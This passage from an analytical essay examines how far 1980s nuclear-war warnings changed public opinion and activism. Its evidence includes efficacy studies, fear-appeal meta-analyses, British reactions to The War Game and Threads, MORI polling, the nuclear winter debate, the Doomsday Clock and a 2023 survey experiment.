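A correlation of 0.50 means that efficacy accounts for about 25 percent of the variation in activism, while disagreement with policy accounts for about 55 percent. These figures are probably too high, because Darland recruited committed activists and compared them with inactive people, leaving out many of those in between. The ranking of the factors is also uncertain because the sample was so small. The activists were alarmed and thought the government was making things worse, but efficacy was clearly not the main thing that distinguished them.

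Activists' faith in protest was also modest. Darland asked people to rate four strategies for promoting disarmament, each from 0 for "not at all effective" to 3 for "very effective". Activists gave an average total of 7.0 out of 12, against 5.8 for the others. If belief in the method decided who acted, the gap would probably be wider. Some activists may have kept protesting because they thought it was right. Activists also scored higher on another scale, which included the statement that one sometimes ought to support a cause "even if the probability of success is small".

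*The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, found that people who thought citizens could make war less likely were more distressed about it. People who trusted political leaders were less distressed. They may have left the problem to those leaders, while people who thought citizens could help prevent war may have felt partly responsible for doing so.

According to Fiske's review, activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, far more often than other people, and had role models, friends and relatives who supported what they were doing. The theories leave out both factors. People whose friends are going to a meeting need much less confidence that it will influence the Soviet government to go along. Most activists had also been politically active on other issues, so some of their apparent response to the nuclear threat may have been habit.

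### Confidence in what?

These studies disagree partly because researchers measured efficacy in different ways. The broadest measure was Julian Rotter's scale of whether people think their lives depend on their own behaviour or on outside forces such as luck. Schatz cites a review of 30 studies that compared scores on this scale with social and political action. Nineteen found no relationship, five found the expected one, four found the opposite and two had contradictory results.

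Questions about political influence predicted who acted somewhat better, but still inconsistently. Researchers often asked people whether they agreed that public officials don't care much what "people like me think". A person could disagree because her senator had once fixed a problem with her pension, and still think nobody in Washington would listen to her about missiles.

Questions about nuclear war itself gave the most consistent results. Of the eight relevant studies that Schatz lists, five found that people who believed they could reduce the threat of nuclear war were more active against it. In two, the results depended on which activity the researchers measured, and one found no relationship.

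Schatz tested these distinctions on 390 students at the University of Massachusetts, about a third of whom answered questions on nuclear war. Some rated their influence over government in general and others their influence over the nuclear threat. He also varied whether the statements were about the student personally or about what people in general can achieve. The belief "I can reduce the threat of nuclear war" predicted antinuclear activity better than the belief "I can influence the government". When the statements were impersonal, the two kinds of belief predicted activity about equally well.

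The finding makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak. Only about 32 students received each combination of questions on nuclear war. By 1991 few of them were doing anything about the subject, and their average activity score was 1.38 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 6. Schatz doubted that nuclear war was still a good issue for testing the idea.

One letter to Congress will not end the arms race, but a million might have some effect, so whether a person writes may depend on whether they judge their letter alone or together with everyone else's. In a 1990 study that Schatz cites, antinuclear activity had a correlation of 0.31 with belief in individual influence and 0.29 with belief in the influence of citizens working together. The two beliefs had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, so people who said they could make a difference may have been imagining themselves as part of a movement.

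### Whether confidence comes first

Even a strong link between confidence and activism would leave much unexplained. By Mohr's figures, about 82 percent of the public felt helpless, while 70 percent of activists thought they could have an impact. If 1 percent of the public were activists (an invented figure) and Mohr's two questions were equivalent, then 1,800 out of 10,000 people would feel able to make a difference, and 70 of those, or about 4 percent, would be activists. Of the 8,200 who felt helpless, 30 would be activists, or about 0.4 percent. Confident people would be about ten times as likely to be activists, but about 96 percent of them would not be activists.

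Persuading everyone that they had influence would therefore not turn everyone into an activist. It might not even produce the tenfold increase, because activism may create confidence as well as result from it. Activists learn how Congress works and sometimes win a local vote. The time they spend on petitions may also convince them that their petitions matter.

The questionnaires made this problem worse. Schatz asked students whether signing petitions could reduce the threat of nuclear war and how often they had signed one for that purpose. A student who had just called petitions useless would feel foolish admitting to having signed many. Matching the questions about belief to the questions about action should make belief a better predictor of action, but some of the improvement may come from students' wish to seem consistent.

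*The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism* (Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue, 2000) casts more doubt on the idea that a sense of efficacy decides who acts. The researchers measured people's attitudes, sense of efficacy and sense of support from others, then asked what they intended to do and gave them several opportunities to do it. Attitudes predicted both intentions and actions, and attitudes towards antinuclear activities were better predictors than attitudes towards nuclear weapons in general. Neither efficacy nor support from others was a significant predictor.

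This result may conflict less with the earlier studies than it seems to. People who think letters to Congress are useless presumably don't have a favourable attitude to writing them, so the measure of attitudes could already include some of the effect of efficacy. Efficacy could also matter for the decision to spend years in a movement but not for small actions offered in a laboratory. Either way, the result is a problem for the view that efficacy is the missing factor.

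To settle the question, researchers would have to raise the sense of efficacy of randomly chosen people and track what they did over the next year or two. McClenney and Neiss came closest, but used only a single message. Schatz noted that his results did not show how to raise anyone's sense of efficacy. Decades later, Astrid Kause, a psychologist who helped map the later research, still counted people's reasons for antinuclear activism among the open questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*.

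### What research on health campaigns adds

Researchers have tested fear appeals much more thoroughly on health than on nuclear war. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combined the results of 127 articles from 1962 to 2014, with 248 samples and more than 27,000 people, according to PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*. On average, fear appeals had a modest positive effect of about 0.29 standard deviations. They worked better when they told people how to avoid the threat, when they recommended a one-time action, and when the audience included more women.

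Tannenbaum's team found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. That counts against the strong form of Witte's model, in which frightening people who feel helpless makes them less likely to act. It also makes the drop among the men in McClenney and Neiss's study look more like chance, or an effect specific to nuclear war. Their result for women fits the overall pattern.

Witte and Mike Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) also found that strong fear appeals were more persuasive than weak ones, and that strong fear with a strong efficacy message changed behaviour most. Its less reassuring finding was that strong fear with a weak efficacy message produced the most defensiveness. The two reviews are compatible if some people become defensive but enough others follow the advice that the average still moves in the intended direction.

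Albarracín pointed out in Medical Xpress (2015) that most of these experiments compared groups who saw more or less frightening content, not necessarily frightened people with unafraid ones. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they needed would usually work better. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes continuing disagreement among researchers and health organisations, including some critics' view that fear appeals work only in rare cases.

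Even in health research, few studies measure whether people act on a message. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people shown a flipchart with a fear appeal and people shown one without.

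Health campaigns also have an advantage that antinuclear campaigns lacked. A smoker who quits reduces her own risk of lung cancer even if nobody else does, and a vaccine protects the person who receives it. A woman who joined a freeze group in 1983 put in the effort herself, but would be safer only if enough other people joined and two governments changed their policies. She also had to keep going to meetings for years, whereas fear appeals work best for things people do only once. The health results are therefore a better guide to whether a frightening film could get viewers to sign a petition than to whether it could build a movement.

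## How British audiences responded to The War Game and Threads

The BBC made Peter Watkins's *The War Game* in 1965 but refused to broadcast it, and for nearly twenty years British peace campaigners showed it to audiences. The film, about 50 minutes long, depicts a Soviet nuclear attack on Kent, with firestorms, radiation sickness and policemen who kill the dying. British officials feared what such a film would do to viewers. By the mid-1980s television had shown it and two longer dramas on the same subject, but researchers did much less to measure the British response than the American one.

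### Why the BBC withheld The War Game

On 26 November 1965 the BBC announced that it had judged *The War Game* "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". In its statement, reproduced in The National Archives' *BBC film censored*, the BBC said the decision was its own and not the result of outside pressure. It was particularly concerned about "children, the very old, or the unbalanced", according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *The War Game*.

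*Who banned the war game?* (Cook, 2017) uses Cabinet Office papers to show that officials had other worries in private. The BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had planned for nuclear war as Cabinet Secretary, and he asked his successor, Sir Burke Trend, to have the government look at the film. Trend and four other officials watched it on 24 September. Three days later, Trend drafted a memo asking whether his colleagues agreed that, compared with other violent films on television, it was not a "horror" film they could object to on grounds of decency. They could then object only that it was misleading or that showing it would be politically inexpedient. Trend thought it might cause "unnecessary and undesirable alarm and despondency" and restart the public argument over Britain's bomb and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

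According to Cook, the government also had reason to fear that viewers who saw how little the existing civil defence precautions would achieve might demand more of them. It was preparing to cut spending on civil defence, so it did not want the film to increase support for shelters any more than for disarmament.

Historians still disagree about who was responsible. James Chapman's *The BBC and the Censorship of The War Game (1965)* (2006) attributes the decision to Normanbrook, supported by the director-general, Hugh Greene. Cook gives the government a larger role, arguing that the prime minister, Harold Wilson, avoided a formal ban but let civil servants pass on their criticisms so that the BBC would be blamed for whatever followed. The public explanation may still have been partly sincere, since Greene later said the film had horrified him more than it had Normanbrook.

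Everyone involved was guessing how audiences would react to The War Game. The BBC promised to show the film to invited groups and could have surveyed them before and after, but no such survey is known.

### Six million people in cinemas and public halls

The ban made The War Game famous. The film had a limited cinema release in 1966 and won an Oscar, and CND and other groups hired it to show in schools and public halls. They hired it often in the early 1980s. When the BBC finally broadcast it in July 1985, the presenter Ludovic Kennedy estimated that as many as six million people had already seen it.

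By then *The War Game* was a "highly effective recruiting tool" for peace groups in several countries, according to Shaw (2006) in *The BBC, the State and Cold War Culture*. This historian's judgment is plausible, but no one seems to have compared the people who joined after a screening with similar people who had not been to one. People who went to a CND film show were probably half-persuaded before they arrived. Unlike people watching television alone, they also met local activists who could tell them when the next meeting was, which gave them the useful next step that the efficacy theories call for. CND could also tell its audiences that the authorities did not want the public to see the film, because the BBC had kept it off television.

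BBC2 showed *The War Game* in 1985, in a season marking forty years since Hiroshima. The broadcast was a poor test of what officials had feared in 1965, because the public had already been watching nuclear war on television for three years. The BBC had shown *A Guide to Armageddon*, a science programme about the effects of a bomb on London, in 1982. ITV had shown *The Day After* in 1983, and the BBC had shown *Threads* in 1984.

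### The Day After on ITV

ITV showed *The Day After* on 10 December 1983, three weeks after its American broadcast and less than a month after the first American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in Berkshire. Michael Heseltine, the defence secretary, saw a political message in the film and asked for the right to reply. *'Day After' wanted* (The Press, 1983) reports that he was the first British politician to demand this for a work of fiction. One television executive wondered how anybody could balance a story about the after-effects of a nuclear attack, asking, "Show the nice after-effects?" Broadcasters offered Heseltine a place in a 55-minute discussion, which he said would not meet his need.

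The polling company MORI asked about unilateral disarmament on 8 and 9 December, before the broadcast, and again on 11 and 12 December, after it. Ipsos' *Nuclear weapons and disarmament* reports that 26 percent in both polls thought Britain should get rid of its nuclear weapons even if other countries kept theirs. The share who thought it should not was 69 percent in the first poll and 70 percent in the second.

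These polls are the nearest British equivalent to the American surveys taken around *The Day After*, and they also found no change in opinions on policy. If each sample had about a thousand people, though, a change of up to four percentage points could have gone undetected. The second poll also measured the effect of more than the film, because Heseltine defended NATO and the missiles on the radio on 11 December, according to the catalogue entry *Michael Heseltine defends nuclear policy following The Day After film showing* (Learning on Screen, 1983). He may have offset some of the film's effect.

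The question could also miss a change in opinion, because a viewer who now wanted a treaty with Moscow might still reject giving up British weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own. The two polls are evidence against the fear that one evening's television would turn the country unilateralist, but they did not measure distress or despair.

### Threads and its missing survey

Mick Jackson, who had made *A Guide to Armageddon*, directed *Threads* from a script by the Sheffield writer Barry Hines. It covers 13 years in Sheffield, including the city's destruction, mostly through two families whose children are about to marry. Jackson admired *The War Game* when it was "at its coolest and most factual". But in the BFI's *The night the country didn’t sleep*, he said Watkins's one mistake was to add his own anti-war feelings, which let critics dismiss the film as left-wing propaganda. Jackson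 worked in the BBC's science department and gave *Threads* the narrator and manner of a science documentary.

BBC2 broadcast *Threads* on 23 September 1984 to 6.9 million people, according to Lloyd's *‘The end of the world as we know it’*. If Kennedy's estimate of the audience for *The War Game* was right, more people saw *Threads* that night than had seen the earlier film in nineteen years. The next evening BBC2 showed *On the 8th Day*, a documentary about nuclear winter. The BBC had announced the two programmes together in a press release, preserved as The National Archives' *Nuclear war on TV*.

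Neil Kinnock, the leader of the opposition, took the opposite view to the officials of 1965, though he had no more evidence about viewers than Trend had. He wrote to Hines and Jackson the morning after the broadcast to thank them. He told them not to worry that horrifying films might harden people to the real thing, because "the dangers of complacency are much greater than any risks of knowledge".

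No before-and-after study of *Threads* has been found. The BBC routinely asked panels of viewers how much they had appreciated its programmes, but even a very high score would show only that people thought the film was good. Hines's papers might tell us more. The University of Sheffield's archive catalogue entry, *Threads*, lists 15 folders on the film, some of them partly closed for data protection. Nobody seems to have published a count or analysis of letters from viewers. Such letters would in any case come only from people moved enough to write, and the calls to the White House had the same problem.

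An ordinary opinion poll would probably have missed any effect of *Threads*. Its 6.9 million viewers were about 12 percent of the British population, whereas at least a third of Americans saw *The Day After*. Even if *Threads* had converted one viewer in ten to unilateral disarmament, national support would have risen by only 1.2 points, well within the error of a normal poll. Detecting that change would have required a panel study of viewers.

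Lloyd cites a Gallup poll, published in January 1985, in which 48 percent of British teenagers thought that nuclear war was likely and that they would probably not survive it. The poll cannot show that *Threads* caused this fear, even though it was published soon after the film aired, because a single poll cannot show a change. Among American teenagers, the expectation of annihilation had grown even before *The Day After* aired.

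### British opinion from 1980 to 1987

MORI's whole series on unilateral disarmament helps to put the films in proportion.

| Date of MORI poll | Britain should get rid of its nuclear weapons, even if others keep theirs | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| October 1981 | 23% | 69% |
| January 1983 | 23% | 72% |
| March 1983 | 32% | 62% |
| May 1983 | 19% | 72% |
| October 1983 | 25% | 73% |
| 8–9 December 1983 | 26% | 69% |
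| 11–12 December 1983 | 26% | 70% |
| November 1986 | 31% | 63% |
| May 1987 | 24% | 70% |
| June 1987 | 24% | 70% |
| December 1987 | 30% | 60% |

The MORI polls have no reading between December 1983 and November 1986, the period that includes *Threads*, its repeat on BBC1 and the broadcast of *The War Game*. Support was five points higher at the end of the gap. The films could have contributed to this rise, but so could the explosion at the Chernobyl reactor, which happened in the same three years. By May 1987 support was back to 24 percent. It had also fallen from 32 to 19 percent in two months of 1983, with no film to explain the change. MORI changed its wording between some of these polls, which probably accounts for part of the movement.

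Gallup's results varied even more. Peace News' *Bruce's Tribe*, which collects polls on the subject, gives 21 percent support for unilateral disarmament in September 1980, 33 percent in August 1986 and 44 percent a month later, although the last two questions were nearly the same. Campaigners knew that wording mattered. In a newspaper report by Charles Laurence, Julian Lewis, who opposed CND, complained that CND's poll question implied that keeping nuclear weapons meant using them. Meg Beresford of CND replied that the question Lewis had commissioned from Gallup implied a threat from Russian missiles.

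Opinion on American missiles was less settled, and it seems to have depended on how much people trusted the American government. In October 1981, MORI found that the public favoured a British deterrent but opposed American nuclear weapons in Britain, according to a summary held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Opposition had weakened by September 1983, when 45 percent accepted cruise missiles and 44 percent did not, according to Ipsos' *Cruise missiles*. On 25 October, the United States invaded Grenada, a Commonwealth country, over Margaret Thatcher's objections. A week later, acceptance had fallen to 38 percent and opposition had risen to 50 percent.

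Fear of American recklessness is the obvious explanation for this shift. In late October, 73 percent told MORI that the Americans would fire the missiles even if the British government objected, according to Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons*. The following month, 74 percent told a National Opinion Poll survey that they wanted a British officer to share control of the launch, even at a cost of a billion dollars, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The shift came before *The Day After* was broadcast in either America or Britain. Opinion on a nuclear policy could evidently move by six or seven points within weeks when the news bore directly on that policy.

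Opinion continued in the same direction after the ITV broadcast. NZPA-AFP's *Cruise opposition up* reported a Gallup poll that CND commissioned in the spring of 1984. Opposition to cruise missiles had risen from 50 to 53 percent in a year, and support for keeping the existing American bases had dropped from 57 to 49 percent. *The Day After* may have contributed. But 65 percent did not trust the American government to consult the British, and the invasion of Grenada was a better reason for that distrust than any film.

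In 1983, an average of 30.1 percent of adults named nuclear weapons among the most important issues facing the country. By 1987 the figure had fallen to 18.1 percent, according to RUSI's *Forty years on from the Greenham Common protests*. The Labour Party, which favoured unilateral disarmament, lost the general elections heavily in both years. Many people therefore saw nuclear weapons as an important issue while voters were rejecting the policy that campaigners wanted. If *Threads* raised the share who held this view, it did not prevent a large fall within three years of its broadcast.

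CND's membership is a better sign of action than any of these polls. National membership rose from a few thousand at the end of the 1970s to roughly 100,000 by the mid-1980s, and then declined. Most of the growth came before *Threads*, while the government was preparing for the cruise missiles and people were ridiculing its civil defence booklet *Protect and Survive*. Local showings of *The War Game* may have brought in some of the new members, but the national totals don't show how many joined because of the film rather than the missiles.

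### Memories of childhood terror

The reputation of *Threads* comes mostly from what people said about it decades later. Lloyd quotes Chris West, who was 13 when his school showed the film in what he believes was a religious studies lesson. He had nightmares for years, and sirens made him freeze even in the daytime. A Spectator writer who watched the original broadcast at 11 called it an "epochal" choice for many viewers in *Those remaking Threads mustn't soften the horror*. People in broadcasting came to call 23 September 1984 "the night the country didn't sleep", though about seven in eight people had not watched.

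There is no reason to doubt that the film terrified some children. Recollections may reveal fears that children hid from their parents, which the American survey of parents after *The Day After* would have missed.

But these accounts cannot show how common the terror was. If *Threads* gave nightmares to only one viewer in a hundred, that would still be 69,000 people, enough to supply forty years of articles and documentaries. Viewers who were not frightened have little to recount, and editors do not seek them out. Memories also change as people retell them. Someone who has read many times that *Threads* scarred a generation may remember being more frightened than they were, or may attribute to the film a dread that came from several programmes, the news and a leaflet about whitewashing windows.

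We also can't tell from nightmares what people believed or did. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, observes that *Threads* offered no advice and left viewers thinking that the best they could hope for was instant death. That seems likely to encourage fatalism, but published memories seldom include whether a child who lay awake in 1984 went on to join CND at 18, vote Conservative or lose interest in the subject.

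A random sample avoids some of these problems. *Opinion Poll (Feb 2023)*, by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found that people remembered the 1980s debates about the global effects of nuclear war better than they knew more recent information. This is good evidence that the decade's warnings were memorable, but a poll taken about forty years later can't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

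## Nuclear winter, the Doomsday Clock and warnings from scientists

Ben Wattenberg thought that changing people's minds required new, verifiable facts that they heard repeatedly. The nuclear winter campaign came closer to meeting these conditions than any film. It began with a calculation that other scientists could check, and television news was still covering it more than a year later. But nobody seems to have surveyed the public just before and after the announcement, so there is much less evidence about its effects than about those of *The Day After*.

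### From a Martian dust storm to Parade

When the spacecraft Mariner 9 reached Mars in late 1971, a dust storm covered the whole planet. The dust absorbed sunlight, which warmed the upper air and left the ground much colder than usual. Sagan (1983) wrote in the *Parade* article *Nuclear Winter* that he and his colleagues James Pollack and Brian Toon then calculated how much volcanic dust should cool the Earth, and that their results agreed well with measurements. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would fill the air with smoke after a nuclear war. Sagan's group, which now included Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman, calculated the combined effects of the smoke and dust. Their study became known as TTAPS, from the initials of their surnames.

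The nuclear winter researchers modelled several dozen possible wars. In the main case, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. Sunlight at the ground fell to a few percent of normal. Temperatures on land, except near the coast, dropped to −25°C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. Nearly all crops and farm animals in the Northern Hemisphere would die, and most human survivors would starve. A war of only 100 megatons, all of it on cities, had almost as severe effects.

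The publicity began months before the study appeared. Scientists reviewed the findings at a private meeting in April 1983, and that month the organisers of a planned conference hired a public relations firm, Porter Novelli. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the firm's chairman put the final cost of the campaign at $100,000. Powell describes how the firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to illustrate the darkened Earth and helped arrange a satellite link with scientists in Moscow. *Parade* ran Sagan's article on 30 October, and the conference opened in Washington the next day with 500 participants and about 100 media representatives. *Science* published the TTAPS paper on 23 December, almost eight weeks later.

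The firm's chairman had worried that the American invasion of Grenada, five days before the article, would crowd out the story. He later decided that it had helped, because the military restricted coverage of the invasion and reporters came home needing another subject.

The advice to write to Reagan and Andropov appeared in a box headed "Something you can do", and *Parade* promised to deliver the letters. A count of those letters would directly measure action, but no published count has been found. Sagan had little else to suggest to ordinary people. At the conference, J. Salatun, a member of the Indonesian parliament, told him that all anyone could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan answered that "you can do a lot more than just pray", but by Powell's account he named nothing specific. His second *Parade* article, "We Can Prevent Nuclear Winter" (September 1984), made recommendations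 only for governments.

### How many people saw the article

Accounts of *Parade*'s reach differ by a factor of eight. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* says more than 10 million Americans received it. An Independent Institute opinion piece says *Parade* claimed 50 million readers, and Powell gives 80 million.

Circulation figures are the best check on these readership estimates. Time put *Parade*'s circulation at 23 million in early 1985, the highest of any American periodical. Editor & Publisher's *Time Marches On for Parade Group Leader* gives consistent figures, with circulation growing from 20 million in 1977 to 37 million by the time the magazine's head retired in 2000. The article therefore probably reached a little over a quarter of American homes. Fifty million readers would mean about two per copy, which is believable, but eighty million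 would mean about three and a half, more than the average household contained.

The 50 million figure is for *Parade* as a whole, so it doesn't measure how many people read Sagan's article. Readers could skip the article, whereas anyone who sat through *The Day After* saw a depiction of nuclear war.

### What the polls recorded

Between 1983 and 1985 the polling firm Yankelovich, Skelly & White repeatedly asked Americans how much they worried about nuclear war. In June 1983, 51 percent said "a lot". The figure rose to 59 percent in late September, after the loss of the Korean airliner, and to 60 percent in early December. Nearly all the rise came before the public had heard of nuclear winter.

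Powell suggests that worry had reached a saturation point. That may be partly right, but in December another 25 percent said that they worried "a little", and any of them could have become more worried. A simpler explanation is that neither Sagan nor *The Day After* increased worry enough for a national poll to detect. They may have had more effect on how prominent the issue was in people's minds. In one poll that December, 18 percent named nuclear war as the country's main concern, twice the average for the year. The film is the more likely cause, since it had aired less than three weeks earlier.

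A belief closer to Sagan's message did change. In March 1982, 53 percent of Americans told the *Los Angeles Times* that they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war, and by November 1985, 63 percent said so. With samples of 1,503 and 2,041 people, chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Predictions of months of cold and famine could well have made survival look worse, but so could *The Day After* and many other events between the two polls.

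Another poll surveyed 1,017 adults in January 1985, a few weeks after a National Academy of Sciences panel had put nuclear winter back in the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* (1985) reported growing concern about nuclear war but less worry about unemployment, which leaves people more room for other worries.

None of these questions mentioned nuclear winter. No known poll from the 1980s asked Americans whether they had heard of it, whether they believed it, or whether believers wanted different policies from everyone else. The idea probably contradicted little that most people believed. *Public mood*, an analysis of opinion surveys published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984, found that Americans already thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange.

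Television mostly treated the theory as settled. In clips collected by Retro Report, NBC's John Chancellor told viewers in August 1984 that it was "not some peacenik nightmare". In another clip, from that December, the network reported that the academy's panel agreed with Sagan. David Rubin and Constance Cummings studied the networks' coverage in 1989. According to Powell, they found that journalists already assumed nobody would survive a nuclear war, so they accepted new evidence of this without question and then largely ignored it.

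Even if a poll had shown that most Americans believed Sagan, it would not have shown what they wanted done. Buckley had already taken nuclear winter as a reason to trust deterrence. The article in Reason used it to argue for newer weapons, civil defence and Reagan's missile shield. It argued that burning cities produce most of the smoke, so military planners should aim at missile silos instead. It also argued that a freeze would be the worst response, because it would preserve the older Soviet weapons most likely to cause a nuclear winter.

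### The dispute over "nuclear autumn"

The disagreement among scientists was mostly about quantities. The TTAPS team estimated the smoke by multiplying four numbers:

smoke = area set alight × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × share of the burned fuel that becomes smoke

Nobody could measure any of these for a real nuclear war, and errors in the estimates multiply. If each were 50 percent too high, the smoke estimate would be five times the true amount.

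The amount of smoke matters a great deal because of how it blocks light. In the simplest model, the share of sunlight that reaches the ground is e^(−τ), where τ is proportional to the smoke overhead. Suppose the original estimate lets through 3 percent, in line with Sagan's "few percent". Smaller amounts of smoke then give these results:

| Smoke, compared with the original estimate | Sunlight reaching the ground |
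|---|---|
| All of it | 3% |
| Half | 17% |
| One fifth | 50% |
| One tenth | 70% |

Some weapons experts thought that TTAPS had overestimated the smoke by a factor of ten. On this simple calculation, a tenth of the smoke would produce a dull day rather than near-darkness.

The smoke formula also helps explain why the 100-megaton war looked so bad. That war had a fiftieth of the main case's explosive power but about half as many explosions over cities (1,000 compared with roughly 2,000), and the team assumed that more fuel would burn around each one.

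Critics also objected to how the model spread the smoke. It treated the atmosphere as a single column that varied only with height, and assumed that a uniform cloud covered the whole hemisphere from the first day. A real cloud would have gaps, and if the same smoke gathered over half the sky, half the sunlight would come straight through. The model also left out the oceans, which hold enough heat to warm the air over nearby land.

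In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published a reappraisal of nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs*. They expected something more like a "nuclear fall", or autumn, with effects that varied from place to place. It could still ruin harvests, especially after a war in spring, but it probably would not kill everyone. The climate scientist Michael MacCracken told Retro Report that global models had produced smaller effects than Sagan's.

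Sagan had admitted in *Parade* that the effects might prove more modest than his team had calculated. In a later exchange, he compared the uncertainty to Russian roulette, asking whether anyone about to pull the trigger would act differently if one chamber were loaded instead of five or six. This is a good argument against starting a nuclear war, which hardly anyone was proposing, but a weaker one for a particular size of arsenal, because Sagan's threshold of about a thousand weapons depended on the disputed numbers. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) had himself written that apocalyptic predictions need better evidence than claims with less at stake.

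The dispute over nuclear winter continued after the 1986 article. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* cites a 1989 article called "New Models Confirm Nuclear Winter" and another called "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) recounts how the dispute has carried on into this century. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not cause a global winter. A 2022 study estimated that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within three years.

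### Whether the dispute cost the warning its credibility

The theory lost standing among some scientists. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile account, quotes two academics, Rathjens and Emanuel, who complained of this in 1986. Smithsonian magazine describes colleagues who resented Sagan for using his fame for advocacy, and conservatives who attacked him personally. William F. Buckley called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". By one account Sagan had contributed little of the science, but people tended to link nuclear winter with him alone, so anyone who disliked him had a reason to distrust the theory.

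None of this is evidence about the public. Showing that the dispute made the public less likely to believe the warning would require polling from before and after 1986 on belief in nuclear winter, or on trust in the scientists who warned of it, and no such polling has been found.

The nuclear winter theory faded from view. The Scientist's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold* reported in 1989 that it had made front pages worldwide and then disappeared from them, and Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate that largely died down after the 1980s. But *The Day After* faded from view within weeks without any scientific scandal, so the theory's fading does not by itself show that people stopped believing it. By 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev were talking, which made all news about nuclear war less urgent.

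Historians who think the idea of nuclear winter lasted also have no measurements of how many ordinary people believed it. Paul Edwards, whom Powell quotes, says that nuclear winter had gained a permanent place in the popular political imagination by the time of the reappraisal. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons despite the controversy.

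The closest thing to a count comes from the 2023 Cambridge poll, taken some forty years later, in which 9.1 percent of American and 5.4 percent of British respondents said they had a good understanding of nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s. Both figures are low, though many respondents were too young to remember the decade. They are more consistent with a public that forgot the details than with one that followed the scientific argument and changed its mind.

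### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock expresses a warning as a single number. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, decided when to move it until his death in 1973, when a board of experts at the Bulletin took over. The board judges the danger without using a formula, and it moved the Clock four times in the 1980s.

| Year | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons the Bulletin gave |
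|---|---|---|
| 1980 | From 9 to 7 | Both superpowers still treated nuclear weapons as essential to their security, and disarmament had stalled |
| 1981 | From 7 to 4 | The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election |
| 1984 | From 4 to 3 | The arms race and the breakdown of communication between the superpowers |
| 1988 | From 3 to 6 | The treaty banning intermediate-range missiles |

No study seems to have tested whether any of these announcements changed public attention, concern or policy views. Comparing the Clock with opinion polls cannot fill the gap, because the board was responding to the same news as the public. Suppose that concern depends on both events and the Clock:

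concern = a × events + b × Clock

If the board sets the Clock by looking at events, so that Clock = c × events, then

concern = (a + bc) × events

The polls can measure only the sum, a + bc. Concern would rise and fall with the Clock in the same way whether the Clock had a large effect or none. The Clock also moved only four times in the decade, which leaves very little to compare.

The Clock's effect is easier to judge from periods when its setting and events diverged. Between June and September 1983, the share of Americans who worried "a lot" about nuclear war rose by eight points while the Clock stayed at four minutes. The board then moved it to three minutes, the closest to midnight since the 1950s, but worry was no higher in early February 1984 than it had been in December. The Clock stayed there for almost four years, during which the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war fell.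 Evidently, the public could become alarmed without a change in the Clock, and the three-minute setting did not keep people alarmed.

Even this is weak evidence that the Clock had no effect. On 16 January 1984, Reagan gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union, which may have calmed some of the people whom the Clock had worried. Newspapers also reported the Clock's move alongside the reasons for it, so a reader who became anxious could have been reacting to the collapse of the missile talks rather than to the Clock. Researchers could separate the effect of the Clock from that of the news by giving everyone in a survey the same news and telling a random half the Clock's setting as well.

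### An experiment with nuclear winter information

Paul Ingram's Cambridge poll used random assignment to test information about nuclear winter. On 25 January 2023 he surveyed 3,000 members of an online panel, half in Britain and half in the United States. The Bulletin had made its annual Clock announcement the day before, as IFLScience's *We Are Not Frightened Enough* mentions. The announcement could have affected everyone's answers, but it cannot explain a difference between randomly assigned groups.

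In each country, 750 people first answered questions about nuclear winter, including how many people they thought would die from blast, radiation and starvation. They then looked for a minute at two graphics on the 2022 famine study, with a note that scientists still disputed the scale of the effects. The other 750 skipped this part. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized bombs over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They were asked how strongly they would support various responses.

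| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| Both countries | 315 of 1,500 (21.0%) | 266 of 1,500 (17.7%) |

Ingram describes all his results as statistically significant at the 95 percent level. On a standard two-sided test, neither country's result reaches that level alone, but the combined fall of 3.3 points does, so the effect is probably real and fairly small.

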